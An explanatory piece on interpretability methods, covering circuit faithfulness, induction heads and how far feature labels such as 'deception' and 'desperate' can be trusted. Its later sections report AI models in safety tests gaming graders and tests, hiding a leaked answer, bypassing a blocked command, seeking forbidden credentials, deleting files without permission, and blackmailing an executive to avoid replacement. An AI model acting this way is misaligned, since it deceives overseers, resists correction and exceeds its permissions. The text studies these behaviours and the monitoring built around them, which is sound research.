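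In the finished model, one head does more than any other to lower the repeated name's score. Early in training, that head hardly lowers the score and gives the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention. Copying the head's final weights into the early versions of three models produced 35–68% of the improvement they made by the end of training. A label that fits a head in the finished model may therefore be wrong for an earlier version.

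### Induction heads and learning from examples

The two heads that complete a second "Ada" with "Lovelace" perform what researchers call induction, and the later one is an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads cause in-context learning, a model's ability to use what came earlier in its prompt. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

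In small models made only of attention layers, this ability improved at about the time induction heads formed, and removing those heads reduced it. Removing most other heads seemed to increase it. The paper's explanation was that a model has more to gain from context when its ordinary predictions are damaged.

But "in-context learning" usually means learning a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites, then give an eleventh word to test whether the model produces its opposite. Other researchers had linked this ability to function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so the task is no longer clear. They then insert a head's average output from correct examples and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

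Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and a new question, and removed selected heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance the most, but removing induction heads also hurt it more than removing random heads did.

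That comparison was flawed because the two kinds of head overlap. Function-vector heads typically score higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and removing function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads.

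| Heads removed | Learning a task from examples | Predicting later tokens better than early ones |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same effect as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large drop in accuracy | Smaller effect in those models |

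The original result therefore largely holds on the measure the 2022 paper used, though the difference shrinks in larger models. But the broader claim that induction heads are the main reason large models can learn tasks from examples does not hold up. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which helps explain why induction heads seemed so important in early studies of small models.

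Induction heads may still matter while a model is learning. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on tasks with examples also began to improve. Function-vector heads emerged around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as strong induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the function-vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this, but they left that to future work.

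The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. A head counts as a function-vector head if it makes right answers more likely on tasks with examples, so we would expect removing these heads to hurt such tasks. Induction heads are instead identified by where they attend in repeated sequences of random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which avoids circular analysis but doesn't remove this imbalance. The new label also doesn't explain how a model works out the task from its examples.

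### Several circuits for one behavior

A circuit that reproduces a behavior may be one of several that do. Suppose three heads, A, B and C, add 3, 3 and 1 points to the score of "Mary", and the model chooses "Mary" if the total is at least 2. A circuit with only head A always chooses "Mary", and so does one with only head B. Both are faithful, meaning that each circuit alone does the task as well as the whole model.

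Wang and colleagues had this problem with a simpler circuit that was also faithful. They therefore checked whether a circuit includes everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and nothing else (minimality). In the example, the circuit with only head A is incomplete, because the model still chooses "Mary" without head A. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit did better than the simpler one but failed the hardest tests.

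These criteria don't always settle which heads belong in the circuit. Some of the 26 heads copy the right name only after researchers remove the usual name movers. They help explain what the model can do after that removal, but arguably not how it normally chooses "Mary".

Faithfulness scores also depend on what researchers put in place of the components outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used average activity from sentences with three different names. Averages from the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated, since that is true of all of them. A circuit with no heads for detecting repeats could then get this information from the averages. In an invented example, the whole model favors "Mary" by 3.5 points. Such a circuit favors "Mary" by 3.4 points with averages from the original sentences, a score of 97%, but by only 0.7 points with averages from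 the three-name sentences, a score of 20%.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that an effect from ablating a circuit is "not yet a unique localisation" of the behavior. They also cite 2024 work by Miller and colleagues as an example of a circuit that passed on its test set but proved brittle on different data. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the replacement values, the measure and the test sentences. If another reasonable choice of any of these changes the score a lot, the circuit needs more testing.

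Defenders of circuit research can reply that the exact components matter less than the algorithm. The circuits with only head A and only head B both copy the remaining name, and an algorithm can stay fairly consistent while its components change (see step one). This reply is good when the competing circuits perform the same steps, but weaker when they don't. Dahiya and Blondin found that the early models get the names wrong through a different balance of copying and suppression, and Yin and Steinhardt found that the importance of induction heads changes with a model's size.

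The algorithm also needs its own tests. Wang and colleagues' algorithm gives no answer when both names appear twice, as in "John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small still usually prefers "Mary", so discarding repeated names can't be the whole explanation.

How much the choice between equally good circuits matters depends on the goal. Someone who wants to predict how a model will complete new sentences may need only the algorithm that the circuits share. But removing a behavior requires knowing which components produce it in that particular model, including any that take over when others are removed.

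## A worked case: judging "deception" and "emotion" labels

People now use feature labels to argue about whether a model is deceiving anyone or is in distress. These labels became well known in 2024, when Anthropic reported features related to lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers warned against inferring much from the features' existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without being able to lie, and a model that is able to lie may never do so.

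Some of those features were also hard to find again. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, took 22 safety-related features from an SAE with 1 million features and looked for them in one with 34 million. It found 7 of the 22 in some form. This is one person's count, and some features may have split into narrower ones in the larger SAE, but it is a reason to distrust any particular list of deception features.

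### Feature labels in system cards

Anthropic used SAE features in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, describes monitoring features on a larger scale. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, then flagged training transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1%. They used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

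This is a good use of rough labels, because reviewers can check what the model did. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for its grading criteria. The model's commands are evidence of the misbehavior whether or not the label is right.

The labels matter more when the card uses them as evidence of what the model thought about its actions. In another transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The card describes this as ignoring an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". That goes beyond the evidence, since the feature might also respond to harmless workarounds. Testing the feature on hard negatives, such as approved workarounds, would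 help settle this.

Elsewhere the card is more careful. When the model tried to get around a blocked command, features for secrecy and policy violations were active. But a tool that describes the model's activity in words suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features followed the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. (It also warns that this tool can make up details.)

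In a third case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and used it. It then widened the margin of error on its answer, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but the model's reasoning already suggested that it was trying to hide what had happened. The card also cites the absence of worrying features during the original search as evidence that the leak was an accident. That evidence is weaker, because a feature can stay inactive when a more specific one activates instead.

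Anthropic also found that a feature's label can be a poor guide to what steering it will do. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" feature made such searches less common, because the model more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also made them less common, but then the model did the task by ordinary means.

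### Steering "deception" features

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B to see whether this changed the model's statements about its own experience. The features came from the company Goodfire and had labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

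They first told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. After it responded, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they picked two to four of the features at random and either suppressed or amplified them all. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

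The effect depended on the opening prompt. When the model had instead written about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness, or received no opening prompt, it never claimed to have experiences, whichever way the researchers steered it. They ran 20 trials of each combination.

Berg and colleagues also steered the features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features affect honesty in general, and that models may be "roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations". They stress that this is not direct evidence of consciousness.

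The difference between 96% and 16% is far too large to be chance, but this interpretation relies on the labels. TruthfulQA is a poor test of them because repeating a myth can be an honest mistake. The model that graded the answers had to classify each one as truthful or deceptive, so a merely confused answer could count as deceptive. And because the comparison is between suppression and amplification, the gap could come entirely from amplification making the answers worse.

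One feature's label even seems to predict the wrong effect. The feature is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", so amplifying it should make the model hide that it is an AI. Instead, amplifying it made the model more likely to deny being conscious, and typical denials in the experiment described the model as a machine or a program.

There are at least three other explanations:

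- **Trained disclaimers.** Developers train many models to deny being conscious. Amplifying a feature related to deception might make the model more cautious, so that it falls back on this stock answer, much as amplifying "unsafe and risky code" led to refusals. Berg and colleagues reply that suppression didn't make the model more willing to produce violent, sexual or other restricted content, and didn't produce claims of experience after the other opening prompts. This is reasonable evidence against a general loosening of safety training, but the denials could depend on a more specific mechanism.
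- **Imitation of people.** The model may have learned to describe inner experience from human writing. Berg and colleagues argue that if its claims were role-play, amplifying role-play features should produce more of them. But they acknowledge that a model could imitate human self-descriptions without internally representing this as role-play, in which case their argument doesn't work.
- **General disruption.** They describe no comparison with random features. Suppression also pushed features by as much as −0.6, while SAE features normally can't go below zero. If a feature was already inactive, "suppressing" it added an unnatural change instead of removing anything. The effects weren't confined to honesty either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the toxicity of the model's answers to one set of prompts averaged 1.00 with suppression and 2.05 with amplification. Still, the answers were coherent and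 changed in a consistent direction, which makes simple damage less likely.

Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same opening prompt and asking questions with known answers, such as "Are you breathing right now?" They could also count how often the model adds "see a doctor" to health advice, and repeat the original experiment with random features.

| Explanation | "Are you breathing?" with the features suppressed | "See a doctor" with the features suppressed | Experience claims when steering random features equally strongly |
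|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Still "no" | As common as before | Little change |
| Trained disclaimers | Perhaps "yes" more often | Less common | Little change |
| Imitation of people | "Yes" more often | As common as before | Little change |
| General disruption | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Similar change |

The breathing question is the most useful because a more honest model should still answer "no". If it did, while claiming to be conscious much more often, the honesty explanation would become considerably more plausible. The model still might not be conscious, since it could be honest and mistaken about itself.

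### Four claims about an emotion label

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity that represent emotions. They started from the labels, a list of 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

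$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \bar{x}_{\text{all}}$$

They also removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text, which left one direction, or vector, for each emotion. Labeling a vector "desperate" could mean that it tracks words about desperation, that it tracks desperate situations, that it changes what the model does, or that the model feels desperate.

In early layers, the vectors' responses depend largely on which words appear, so they are similar for a user who is "feeling" an emotion and one who is "not feeling" it. By the later layers, the response to the negated version drops to near zero.

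The later layers also respond to the situation. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same. This comparison works like a hard negative and is good evidence that the vector responds to more than emotional language.

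But the vectors don't identify whose emotion it is. The model uses mostly the same vectors for the user, for fictional characters and for the Assistant, the character it plays in a chat. They also track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood.

The researchers tried to find a lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues, including some in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. This result doesn't rule out a lasting state that the model stores in some other way.

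The evidence that the vectors affect behavior is strong. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%.

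The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that it couldn't pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time with the vector lowered by 10% and about 70% of the time with it raised by 10%. Sometimes it cheated more without any sign of desperation in its text.

Two other results make general disruption an unlikely explanation. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so steering the model toward an emotion doesn't by itself increase it. And without any steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail. The main limitation is that the blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model, because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test.

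Anthropic found that steering Claude Mythos Preview toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more often, so calmer models aren't necessarily safer. The model seemed to spend less time thinking before it acted. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to predict an emotion vector's effect from its name.

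None of these experiments tested whether the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behavior that is modeled on how a person with an emotion behaves and is driven by these internal representations. They write that these "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". The Mythos Preview card likewise doesn't treat activity along emotion vectors as evidence for or against experience. Testing whether a model feels desperate would require an independent measure of feeling, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

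Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the difference between having an emotion and having a functional one may not matter for understanding what a model does. That is fair if the goal is to predict blackmail. But a reader who hears that a model is "desperate" will probably assume the emotion belongs to the model and lasts for a while, and the experiments showed neither.

### Both labels on the claim scale

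The table applies the claim scale from step one to both sets of labels.

| Claim level | Deception and role-play features (Berg and colleagues) | Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Active on these inputs | Found: labels that summarize activating inputs. Missing: the features' activity during the experiment | Found: strong activity on passages that express the emotion |
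| 2. Carries information about the concept in general | Missing: tests on new text and hard negatives | Found: correct responses to a change in dose and to negation. Missing: error rates on ordinary text |
| 3. The model uses the information | Found: large effects of steering. Missing: random features and tests of the other explanations | Found: predicted effects on blackmail and cheating, and a matching pattern without steering. Missing: the route by which the vectors have these effects |
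| 4. Performs a stated operation | Missing: a specific operation to test | Missing: what later parts of the model do with the vectors |
| 5. Necessary or sufficient for a capacity | Missing: tests of whether the model can deceive without the features | Found: no blackmail in one scenario with "desperate" lowered. Missing: the same result across many scenarios |
| 6. Holds in other models | Missing: the same experiment in another model | Found: emotion vectors also affect Mythos Preview. Missing: the same tests in both models |
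| **Highest level supported** | **1** | **3, for the behaviors tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5** |

The deception features reach only level 1, even though steering them strongly affected the model's answers. The experiment shows that changing these features changes certain answers, but not that the model uses information about deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a change in behavior without adequate controls as weak evidence about a feature's role in the model, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence.

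A laboratory therefore couldn't use either set of labels to show that a model is honest or content. The emotion vectors could still be useful for monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that strong activity along vectors such as "desperate" could trigger extra checks on a model's output. Good level 2 evidence from the model's real work would be enough for this use.

### A reporting form

A short form can keep a label together with its evidence. Here it is for the "desperate" vector:

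| Entry | "Desperate" vector |
|---|---|
| Label | Desperation relevant to the current passage, whoever is desperate |
| Claim level | 3, for blackmail in one type of scenario and cheating on seven programming tasks |
| Inputs tested | Stories, ordinary documents, chats and transcripts of safety tests, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Controls | Removal of patterns found in neutral text; steering with other emotion vectors |
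| Interventions | Raising the vector by 5% of typical activity took blackmail from 22% to 72%; lowering it by 5% took blackmail to 0% |
| Known exceptions | Doesn't show whose emotion it is or track a lasting mood; can increase cheating without visible emotion |
| Who wrote the label | Researchers chose the word, and Claude wrote the stories that define the vector |

The last entry matters because labels are made in different ways. Here the researchers chose the word first and then built a vector to match it, whereas automated interpretation starts with a feature and then finds words for it. Newer tools write whole sentences about a model's activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", which assumes that the activity consists of thoughts.

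If the same form were filled in for the features in the Llama experiment, the entry for random-feature controls would be "none described", and the label about concealing an artificial nature would be among the known exceptions. Someone deciding whether to rely on those features would see both problems immediately.

### How a label loses its hedge

A hedge usually gets lost because it is in a separate sentence from the label or in a word that people can drop. In their abstract, Berg and colleagues first describe the features as "associated with deception and roleplay", then call them just "deception features" later in the same sentence. By the end of the paper, they treat the possibility that the same internal machinery may support both truthful answers and truthful introspection as a reason not to train models to stop claiming experience. That advice depends on the honesty explanation, which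 the experiment didn't separate from the others.

The emotion research shows how this can continue from one text to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues put "emotion concepts" in their title. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says models may develop machinery that "emulates aspects of human psychology, like emotions". A note by Stanford's Luo Lab refers in its title to emotions affecting language models, although its text still describes "concepts of emotions". Each change is small, but someone who reads only the last title could easily conclude that the model has emotions.

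The claims about Mythos Preview also became stronger when they were repeated. The system card reports features that "indicate some degree of awareness" that an action is unsafe or breaks rules, and it says that for some transcripts the evidence doesn't clearly show that the model knew it was doing wrong. At least one online summary stated flatly that the model knew its actions were deceptive. Mirror neurons were likewise first proposed as a possible basis for recognizing actions and later treated as an established explanation of understanding.

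Journalists sometimes keep the hedge. Tarre (2026) says near the start of *Anthropic finds emotion patterns shape Claude's behaviour* that the findings don't show that language models feel emotions. This helps readers of the article, but the caveat can be lost when someone quotes only the headline.

Building the limit into the name is safer. "Vector for desperation in the current passage" is clumsier than "desperation vector", but it makes clear that the desperation may belong to someone in the text, so readers are less likely to cite the vector as evidence that Claude feels desperate.
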